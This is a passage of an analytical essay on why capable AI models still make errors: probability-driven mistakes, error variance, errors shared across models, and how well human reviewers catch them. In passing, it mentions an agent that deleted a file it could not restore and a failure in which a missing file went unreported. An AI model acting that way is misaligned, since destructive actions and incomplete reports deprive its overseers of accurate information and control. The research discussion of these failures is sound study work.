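If this mechanism causes the remaining errors, they should occur on cases that are rare in the training data rather than on cases people find hard, and changing the training examples should change where they occur. IBM's *How smart is machine intelligence?* describes such an experiment with the board game Othello. Models that learned from random moves formed a more accurate picture of the game than models that learned from strategic play, because random moves led to many more situations. Bhatia's boards were random too, so randomness alone isn't a remedy. The examples need to cover the cases that will later come up.

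The training text of a large model contains many easy examples, and companies can add more once they learn of a failure. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, writes that the unevenness of the newest models is "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". This is one experienced user's impression, and Humanity's First Exam, published the same month, still found simple errors in leading models. Both can be true if such errors are now so rare that a frequent user has stopped noticing them.

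Training AI models on more text may not fill every gap in their abilities. In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) argue that these abilities are uneven because some brain functions shape behaviour but are hard to infer from behaviour alone. Their examples include common sense, social reasoning and metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking). A written answer, for instance, rarely records how its author noticed and corrected a mistake.

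On this view, errors in these areas should persist as models learn from more text, and most benchmarks would miss these errors because they test abilities AI has already mastered. Humanity's Sixth Sense provides some evidence against this view, since some new models did much better than their predecessors on social questions. Whatever companies are already doing seems to reduce at least some of these errors.

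### Errors that follow the probability of the text

Language models spend most of their training predicting the next word of internet text. McCoy and colleagues reasoned that this should affect the models' performance even on tasks where probability is irrelevant. Their main example is rot-13, a simple code that replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet. Every coded message has exactly one correct decoding, so it shouldn't matter whether the decoded sentence is common.

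Their argument uses Bayes' rule. Given a coded message, the probability of each possible decoding is proportional to the product of two terms:

P(decoding | message) ∝ P(message | decoding) × P(decoding)

The first term measures how well the decoding fits the coded letters, and the second measures how likely the decoded sentence is as text. If the model estimated the fit perfectly, the first term would be zero for every wrong decoding, and the second would make no difference. But its estimates are never quite perfect, so likely sentences have an advantage.

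In one test, GPT-4 had to decode a sentence in which people's names "were chanted for security reasons", but it wrote "changed" instead of "chanted". Suppose that, for some model, the coded letters favour "chanted" by 9 to 1, but "changed" is 50 times as likely in such a sentence. The combined odds are 50 to 9 for "changed", so the model would give the wrong word about 85% of the time. If the letters favoured "chanted" by 999 to 1 for a stronger model, it would choose the right word about 95% of the time, but its remaining errors would still favour the more likely sentence.

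McCoy and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, on eleven tasks. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one. It reversed 97% of word lists correctly when the answer was likely and 53% when it was unlikely. In counting tasks, its accuracy depended more on how often a number appears in text than on how large the number is, and several models did best at multiples of ten.

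Accuracy also depended on how common the task was. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages for the three most common shifts (1, 3 and 13 places), but fewer than 3% for any other shift. It correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but failed when the numbers were 7/5 and 31. The probability of the input usually had little effect, except when the task was to recall a public figure's birthday, which a model can't work out from the name.

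The same mechanism can produce both human-looking and alien errors. A tired proofreader might also read "chanted" as "changed". But someone who can shift letters by 13 places can also shift them by 12, so failing only at the second task is an alien error.

*Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) uses a purer version of the test, in which small models must say which shift produced a string of random letters. Since the strings have no hidden meaning, every shift is equally plausible, and any consistent preference must come from the model.

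Training a model to reason reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of the tests on an early version of OpenAI's o1 in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024). The model's accuracy on coded messages still ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely.

The performance gap between common and rare tasks seemed to have disappeared with o1, but o1 did so well on both that any gap would have been hard to see. On a harder sorting test that used only words beginning with "i", o1 did better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. It formed acronyms almost perfectly from either the first or the second letters of words, but used far more tokens for the second letters.

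A strong model can therefore keep a weakness that its accuracy doesn't reveal until the task gets harder, so it is hard to tell from scores alone whether the models of 2026 still have it. Models that can write and run a short program to decode the message should avoid the problem on this task, and McCoy and colleagues suggest adding such tools. These tools would help less with writing or judgment, where no simple program gives the answer.

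### Errors that change from attempt to attempt

These mechanisms concern which cases a model gets wrong and what it answers. Whether the error comes back on a second attempt is the subject of a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

"Error-incoherence" is the share of a model's error that comes from variance. It is 0% if the model always makes the same error and approaches 100% if its errors are rare slips that change each time.

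For example, each answer to a multiple-choice question with four options can be written as four numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. If A is correct, the correct answer is (1, 0, 0, 0). The error of an attempt is the sum of the squared differences from the correct answer, which is 0 for a right answer and 2 for a wrong one. Bias² is the squared distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is the average squared distance between its individual answers and their average.

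Suppose A is correct, and the model chooses it on 70% of attempts and each of the other three options on 10%. Its average answer is (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), so bias² is 0.3² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.12. Each wrong answer has a squared error of 2, so the average error is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. Variance is the remaining 0.48, or 80% of the error. The table repeats the calculation for other patterns.

| How the model answers when A is correct | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
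|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
| B on 90% of attempts, A on 10% | 1.80 | 1.62 | 0.18 | 10% |
| Each option on 25% of attempts | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 50% |
| A on 70% of attempts, B on 30% | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 70% |
| A on 70% of attempts, each other option on 10% | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 80% |

Hägele and colleagues also found similar patterns with two other versions of the formula. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on software repairs and on questions about science, general knowledge and AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question.

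The clearest result is that, in every setting, models' errors were most incoherent on the questions where they reasoned longest or took the most actions. These questions tended to be harder, so difficulty might have been the cause. To check, the researchers split the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer half was substantially more incoherent, though about equally accurate. Raising the reasoning limit, by contrast, improved accuracy and slightly reduced incoherence for every model but Claude Sonnet 4.

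Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest group, incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, though this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a procedure for finding the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance.

The way error-incoherence is measured could explain part of the pattern for size. The second and fourth rows of the table could describe a weak model and a stronger one on the same hard question. The stronger model is right far more often, but its error-incoherence is 70%, compared with 10% for the weak model. On easy questions, a faulty answer key could have the opposite effect. A flawless model would give the same correct answer every time, and where the key is wrong, this would count as pure bias. Hägele and colleagues assume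 that all labels are correct.

Critics mostly objected to the conclusions. *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, a post by the LessWrong user RobertM, argues that the paper emphasised the results in which larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones, although in most comparisons they were more coherent or no different. RobertM also objects to the word "incoherence", because a model that hardly ever errs can score close to 100% for incoherence, while a broken one that gives the same answer to everything can score 0%. A high score therefore doesn't show that a model is confused or unable to pursue a goal.

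One of the researchers replied that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name. In a revised summary, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between a model's intelligence and its error-incoherence "inconsistent" and say their result for long tasks is the most robust.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions that result too, suggesting that a long chain of reasoning can make more of the options seem plausible than a short one can. The questions would then cause the longer attempts to vary more, whichever model answered them. The experiment doesn't rule this out, which weakens the claim about causes, but someone checking the work could still treat unusually long reasoning as a warning sign.

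*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* says that an agent may lose track of something it read earlier, never look for information it needs, or weigh its goals wrongly. The post proposes repeating the crucial information just before the decision. If the error disappears, the agent had probably lost track of that information. If the error disappears only when the agent gets an explicit chance to ask for information, the agent had failed to look. These tests would be useful for failures such as the unreported missing file, which a single variance score can't explain.

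The paper's findings can hold even though repeated attempts at the same METR task usually all succeeded or all failed. Suppose a program has to pass ten tests, and each time an agent repairs it, the repaired program fails exactly one test, chosen at random. The agent fails the task on every attempt, but when error is measured over the individual tests, as Hägele and colleagues do for software, 90% of it is variance.

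Variance is easier to reduce than bias. Averaging several of o4-mini's answers to a question reduced variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers but left bias unchanged. In the worked example, averaging four answers would cut the error from 0.6 to 0.24. An agent that has already deleted a file can't use this method, because it can't go back and try again.

None of this shows whether the errors are human-like, because a careless person's mistakes also vary from attempt to attempt, and Hägele and colleagues did not compare the models' attempts with repeated attempts by people.

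### Whether models fail like one another

Stronger models seem to share more of their mistakes, so asking a different model may help less. Goel and colleagues used CAPA, their chance-adjusted measure of similarity, to compare 130 models from a public leaderboard on two benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, which covers 14 academic and professional subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. They divided the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. On both benchmarks, more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

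*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler measure, which is how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, the models chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. On another, with 349 models and about 12,000 questions, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

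Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models. On the first leaderboard, the results imply that two models of average accuracy from different companies would agree on about 60% of their shared errors, while two that were each one standard deviation more accurate would agree on about 74%. On the second leaderboard, the rise is smaller, from about 40% to 45%.

These two confirmations are not fully independent, because Goel and colleagues took their models from the larger of the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues used. Models from different companies are not necessarily independent either. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both missed, though the two models have no publicly stated connection.

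Part of the trend could also come from models guessing less. A weak model may choose almost at random when it doesn't know the answer, so two weak models will often choose different options. Once models know enough to rule out the implausible options, they will more often choose the same tempting wrong answer when they err. Agreement between models would then rise even if they shared no new weakness.

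Faulty answer keys would add to the agreement among models' errors. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examines 160 MMLU-Pro questions that all 37 of its models missed. If the models had chosen at random, about 23% of them would have picked the most popular wrong option. The actual share varied by question and was spread fairly evenly between 23% and 100%. Since no model chose the official answer to any of these questions, those answers are worth checking for mistakes.

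*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that, on questions that models got wrong, the failing models chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and erred independently, a majority vote would be right on more than 99% of questions. This also confirms that models' errors coincide, but the paper doesn't test whether they coincide more as models improve.

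### Separating shared difficulty from shared weakness

When two models miss the same question, it is easy to mistake the reason. The question may be hard for anyone, in which case an expert reviewer would know to look closely. Or the models may share a weakness because they learned from similar text, and a reviewer would have no reason to suspect an error.

Goel and colleagues found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so they concluded that difficulty explains little of the trend. This is some evidence for a shared weakness. However, leaderboards record only models' answers, so they can't show whether people would have missed the same questions or chosen the same wrong options.

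To find out whether human difficulty explains the errors that models share, researchers would have to give people the same questions. Suppose 100 of 1,000 questions are hard for people, and two models each miss 50, including 20 that both miss. If each model misses 40 hard questions and ten easy ones, and their errors are unrelated within each group, they would share about 16 errors by chance, so human difficulty would account for most of the overlap. If each model instead misses five hard questions and 45 easy ones, they would share only two or three by chance, and the other 17 or so would need another explanation, such as a weakness that both models have.

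Dividing questions into two groups is too crude for a real study, because questions within a group also differ in difficulty. A better study would measure the share of people who miss each question, then check whether models still tend to miss the same ones among questions that people find equally hard.

A second test is to compare the wrong options that models and people choose. If a question misleads both, models should choose the option that attracts most of the people who get it wrong. Models that agree on an option hardly anyone chooses share an error that people rarely make. The people tested should include specialists with time to think, like those who would check the models' answers.

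The existing evidence suggests that models sometimes share errors because the questions are hard for people too, and sometimes because the models have a common weakness. The medical genetics models gave identical wrong answers on questions where the science is unsettled, which looks like shared difficulty. The failures that models shared on Humanity's Sixth Sense look more like a common weakness, because people found most of that test easy. Early vision networks likewise agreed with one another far more than with people. None of these examples involves the errors that remain when a model is nearly perfect.

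The medical licensing questions that Li and colleagues used would suit the full comparison because so many students tried each one. The comparison would also need a record of how many students chose each option, and enough questions to yield a useful number of errors from models that now answer nearly all of the questions correctly.

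## Whether people can predict and catch the errors

The harm a model's errors do depends partly on whether someone catches them, and people still do most of the checking. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed AI systems, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation.

To catch an error, a reviewer has to examine the case and then recognise the mistake:

share of errors caught = share examined × share recognised once examined

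Errors on hard cases tend to get through at the second step, and errors on easy cases at the first.

### An example with 200 errors

Suppose a model makes 100 errors on hard cases and 100 alien errors on easy ones. Reviewers examine 80% of the hard cases but recognise only 30% of the errors in them, so they catch 24. They examine only 10% of the easy cases and recognise 95% of the errors in them, so they catch nine or ten. The table shows how these numbers change if reviewers also check easy cases at random or have more expertise.

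| Review | Errors caught on hard cases | Alien errors caught | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 24 | 9.5 | 33.5 |
| Random checks raise the share of easy cases examined from 10% to 30% | 24 | 28.5 | 52.5 |
| Experts recognise 60% of errors on hard cases and 99% of alien errors | 48 | 9.9 | 57.9 |
| Both changes | 48 | 29.7 | 77.7 |

Expert reviewers catch twice as many errors on hard cases, but barely more of the errors humans would not expect, because the cases they examine contain only ten of those. Adding random checks triples the number of unexpected errors caught.

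Randomly checking easy cases can catch fewer errors per case than checking more hard cases, but more errors per hour. Suppose the 100 alien errors are spread over 10,000 easy cases. Reviewers would catch 19 more errors by checking another 2,000 cases, or about one for every 105 cases. At a minute per case, each error would take less than two hours to find. If there are 1,000 hard cases, checking the 200 that reviewers had skipped would catch six more errors, or about one for every 33 cases. If each hard case takes an hour, finding each of those errors would take about 33 hours.

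These percentages are invented, and experiments suggest that some of them are too optimistic.

### Where people expect a model to fail

People seem to expect AI to struggle with the same things they do. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) asked 911 people to predict whether ChatGPT 3.5 would solve problems from international school mathematics tests. Other adults had attempted the same problems, which gave a measure of their difficulty for humans. Participants expected the model to get about 90% of the easiest problems right and 65% of the hardest. Its actual accuracy was about 82% and had no relation to how hard the problems were for humans.

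A reviewer with these expectations would look for ten errors per hundred among the easiest problems and 35 per hundred among the hardest, but both groups had about 18 per hundred. The same expectations would be less misleading for a model that fails more often on problems people find harder, as GPT-5.6 Sol did on the Dutch word puzzles.

People also expect an AI system that is good at one thing to be good at others. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that participants kept this belief even after seeing evidence against it.

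Such generalisations can make a more capable model less reliable in use. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, give the example of a model that can do only arithmetic. A user soon learns this and gives it only arithmetic. A second model can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable calculus. If the user concludes that the second model can do all mathematics and gives it single-variable problems, it will make more errors than the first.

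Vafa and colleagues studied how people generalise from a language model's answers. They asked survey participants how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how a model had answered a different question, and then asked again. This produced 18,972 pairs of predictions on questions from 79 tasks. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing how a model answered one didn't change people's expectations about the other.

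The researchers trained a small language model to imitate these judgments and used it to simulate users of eight models, from the small Alpaca to GPT-4. They scored each prediction as follows, where y is 1 if the model was right and 0 if it was wrong, and b is the user's belief that it would be right:

score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

The weight α is how much worse it is to trust a wrong answer than to pass up a right one. With α at 1, a user should rely on the model whenever it seems more likely than not to be right, and GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569. With α at 99, a user should rely on it only when at least 99% sure, and GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, while Alpaca scored highest, at 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that when mistakes do serious harm, more capable models can do worse on the questions people choose to give them.

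The gap between 0.379 and 0.392 is small, however. When α is 99, nearly all of the score comes from questions the model got wrong, so the score roughly equals the user's average doubt that the model would answer those questions correctly. The simulated users gave GPT-4 about a 62% chance of being right on questions it got wrong, and Alpaca about 61%. The researchers also divided each score by the highest score the model could have reached, which removes almost all the credit for making fewer errors. The result is good evidence that people could anticipate GPT-4's errors no better than a much weaker model's, but it doesn't show that they would encounter more errors if they used GPT-4.

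Seeing a model fail at something easy might make people more careful. In Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments, people lowered their expectations more after a failure on an easy problem than after one on a hard problem. Parents also lost more trust in an advice chatbot when its useless answers were further from what a person might have said. Of the parents who saw such answers, 39% chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who saw equally useless but more reasonable answers.

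Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, did not find a similar result, though they had expected to. They showed 577 people a tool that drew diagrams and made errors on either the simplest or the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, with a reward if it succeeded. Those who had seen it fail on simple diagrams bid an average of $0.23, and those who had seen it fail on complex ones bid $0.25. The difference was not statistically significant.

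Neither study measured whether people checked easy cases more carefully afterward, and people who trusted a model less in general still wouldn't know which cases to check. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept errors very unlike human ones if they can learn the pattern. People rely on calculators without difficulty, for example, because they know that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and useless at conversation.

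### How closely reviewers look

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) followed reviewers of a coding agent's work through both steps. They gave 36 people six short Python tasks each. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed its tests in two, and contained a silent defect, which the tests didn't detect, in the other two. The researchers had told participants that passing the tests didn't guarantee correct code.

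In one task, the program had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's code ignored refunds. A tester could expose this error, which rerunning the supplied example would not reveal, by entering a charge and an equal refund and checking whether the balance is zero.

Participants did some checking beyond the required tests in 65 of the 71 silent-defect tasks with usable results, but they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect in only 35 of the 71 (49%). They recognised the defect in 30 of those 35 (86%). They fixed 28 of the 71 defects, including two that they found in other ways.

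Most of the loss therefore came at the first step, as with alien errors in the invented example, and not because people skipped checking altogether. In 23 tasks they made only general checks, such as asking the agent to look over its own code.

Participants' confidence was a poor indicator of whether they had missed a defect. When they missed one, they still rated their confidence at four or five out of five 79% of the time. The time they spent was a better indicator. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't.

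A visible failure may make people look more closely, but perhaps not for long. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task with a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive. If the effect is real, it would make an accurate model's remaining errors harder to catch, because nearly all of the model's answers are correct.

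Other research suggests that reviewers wait for a reason to look closely. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) describes an earlier study of 22 professional analysts checking AI-generated analyses. The analysts first checked what the AI had done, and when something looked wrong, they considered whether the results made sense. The same paper cites evidence that people rely on AI more when its output is hard to check. An error people wouldn't expect may give reviewers no reason to look closely if the analysis is otherwise polished.

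### Recognising a wrong answer

In a second survey, Zhou and colleagues tested only whether people could recognize errors. They showed participants models' answers to questions from the study's five kinds of task. Participants marked each answer as correct, incorrect or avoiding the question, or said that they were unsure. They had to judge every answer they saw, so they couldn't miss an error by not checking.

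Easy sums and a wider range of anagrams were the only questions on which participants rarely accepted wrong answers as correct. On other questions, the researchers found few levels of difficulty at which it would be safe to rely on people's checks. Participants could tell which questions were hard, but they didn't reject more answers as the questions got harder, even though the models made more errors.

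Anagrams stand out because they can be hard to solve but easy to check. Few people could unscramble "elmtweoascnednkg", but anyone who sees the answer "acknowledgements" can compare the letters. A claim about which city within 27 km of Toronto has the most people is much harder to check without a reference. The 95% recognition rate in the invented example fits errors like miscounted mugs, which people can check by counting again, but it is too high for plausible false statements of fact. Most participants were not experts, though, and a specialist might be able to reject some of these answers without a reference.

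Programmers also have trouble judging short pieces of AI-generated code. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested 86 programmers on assertions, lines of code that state what must be true of a program's result. One program returned the items that two lists shared, without repeats. The incorrect assertion for it looked reasonable but failed if an item appeared twice in the first list.

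The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both judgments. Explanations written by a language model didn't help overall. With poor explanations, the programmers were more confident than with none and less accurate than with good ones. The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Newer models would probably make fewer such mistakes, but the remaining ones might be no easier to spot.

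With an accurate model, programmers who rejected assertions at these rates might also reasonably stop taking their own doubts seriously. If only 2% of assertions were wrong, and programmers rejected 49% of the wrong ones and 26% of the right ones, only about 4% of their rejections would be correct.

Larger errors are easier to notice, but people still often miss them. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked AI ratings of teaching videos that contained planted errors. They noticed 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. Even when they noticed a problem, they rarely changed their own ratings.

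People may recognise an error and still not correct it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggested labels and were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort.

Expertise helps people catch errors, as the invented example assumes. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with an AI suggestion beside each one. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced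 programmers. It is therefore plausible that expertise could double recognition on hard cases, but even very experienced radiologists misread more than half the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong.

All of these experiments contained far more errors than a strong model's work would. For example, half of the assertions the programmers judged were wrong, as were 12 of the 40 suggestions to the radiologists. People searching for something miss a larger share of it as it becomes rarer, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) confirms this for people labelling data. In one of its studies, individuals missed more than half of the targets when targets made up only 10% of the items.

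*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that checking can become more expensive as AI becomes more accurate. It also cites an analysis in which supervisors must be paid more to stay vigilant as accuracy rises. The problem is especially serious for random checks of easy cases, where a reviewer may see hundreds of correct answers before a wrong one.

### Whether the model's own signals help

Reviewers could avoid much of this work if a model's signals showed them which answers to check. *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) tested one such signal on 60 graduate-level economics problems. Thirty-eight models answered each problem with and without a red herring, an irrelevant passage that didn't change the answer. They also answered with and without a request for an explanation, and they answered each version five times. In separate conversations, the models rated each problem's difficulty from 1 to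 10 without solving it.

The red herrings lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points. The models' ratings of the original problems correlated only weakly with their accuracy on those problems (−0.185). The table groups the results by rating.

| Model's rating of the original problem | Accuracy without a red herring | Accuracy with a red herring | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 to 4.0 | 67% | 49% | 18 |
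| 4.2 to 6.5 | 68% | 53% | 14 |
| 6.6 to 7.5 | 59% | 49% | 10 |
| 7.6 to 9.5 | 38% | 32% | 6 |

The models could identify the problems they were most likely to fail, but their lower ratings were of little use to a reviewer. Problems in the highest group made up 17% of the cases and contained about 27% of the errors on the original versions, but only 22% with red herrings added. A reviewer who used the ratings to choose problems would have done only slightly better than one who chose at random.

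The loss was greatest on problems that the models had rated easy. This is partly because a model that always fails a problem can't do worse when someone adds a red herring. Models had failed every attempt at 42% of the original problems in the group rated hardest, compared with 14% in the group rated easiest. When Akimitsu left those cases out, the pattern weakened and was no longer significant at the 5% level.

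Akimitsu also suggests that people are least likely to check the problems that a model treats as routine, but the experiment had no human reviewers. Most of these errors were also not residual, because the models got about 41% of the original problems wrong.

The answers contained few signs of error. When asked to explain their answers, the models reasoned correctly 58% of the time without a red herring and 46% with one. But with the red herring, they still gave an explanation about 92% of the time, and their final answer followed from their reasoning almost as often as without it. Someone who checked only whether the derivation was complete and consistent would probably miss the error. To catch it, they would need to solve the problem themselves or compare the result with an independent solution.

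Confidence in a finished answer may be a better signal of error than a rating of how hard the problem looks. How well a system's signals identify its errors could matter more than a small difference in accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. For both to reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

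Even good signals miss some errors, so there is a case for also checking work they don't flag. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this for a US food assistance programme in which AI flags possible payment errors for people to correct. If the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could in principle detect, reviewing only flagged cases would bring 17 jurisdictions to the target error rate. Perfect flagging would bring 21 to the target, while adding ordinary review of unflagged cases to the weaker flagging would bring 25. These results are simulated and concern benefit payments rather than a model's answers, but a reviewer of AI work faces the same choice between improving the flags and checking some unflagged cases.

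### When unlike errors make a team more accurate

Errors that people don't expect are harder to catch by reviewing, but they can be an advantage when people and AI work separately and compare answers. In the earlier example, the person gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong and the model gets 50 wrong. If both attempt every case, and someone identifies the right answer whenever only one of them is right, the pair will fail only on cases that both got wrong. If the person also got all 50 of the model's failed cases wrong, the pair would do no better than the model alone. The pair would get 20 cases wrong if the two shared 20 errors, and about five if their errors were unrelated.

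This arrangement also removes the need to guess where the model has failed, because comparing the two answers reveals most disagreements. However, the person has to do the work as well. That may be acceptable for easy cases, where an independent answer takes seconds, but it would defeat the purpose of using AI for a proof that takes a week.

It takes less work to give each task to whoever is better at it. Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether people could learn to divide tasks this way, using two sets of math problems, one easier for people than the other. People were right on 78% of the easier set and 23% of the harder set, while the AI was right on 66% of each. With equal numbers of each, people alone would average about 51% and the AI alone 66%, but giving people the easier set and the AI the harder one would yield 72%.

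The researchers chose the problems to create this contrast, so the gain of six percentage points isn't typical. The model was also old, and a current model would probably beat people on both sets. But the experiment shows that people who understand how an AI system's errors differ from human errors can make use of the difference.

Many participants didn't learn the best way to divide tasks between a person and the AI. After 60 rounds of choosing between the two and seeing the result, 55% picked the best division when the AI had a name and a chatbot's manner, compared with 73% when the researchers presented it as a "black box." Dreyfuss and Raux attribute the difference to people being less likely to expect an AI to struggle with the same tasks as humans when it seems less human.

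Reviewers who miss different errors can also catch more together than any one of them would alone. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors, and all of them together caught 93. Combining the reports would also combine their false alarms, which Litvak didn't count.

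The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. People may be able to catch some of the omissions that AI systems miss. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) finds that AI checkers of clinical notes have particular trouble noticing omissions, and contrasts this with an earlier study of physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, though they caught only a quarter to a third of each. The two studies used different tasks, so this contrast is only suggestive.

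People and AI also have different strengths when they review research. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed reviews of papers from Nature and related journals. The AI reviewers raised more significant issues than the best human reviewer of each paper, but their comments were correct less often, by six to ten percentage points. A journal could use AI reviews to find possible problems and have a person decide which are real, although the study didn't measure how accurate this would be.

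AI checkers may share some of a model's errors, but they are less likely than people to neglect easy cases. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found no consistent relation between a problem's difficulty and how often AI checkers rejected wrong answers to it. Using different checkers can also help, because one may catch errors that another misses. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that the errors of three leading models overlapped by only 16% to 21% when they checked agents' work. A person could spend the time saved on the cases where the checkers disagree and on a random sample of those where they agree.
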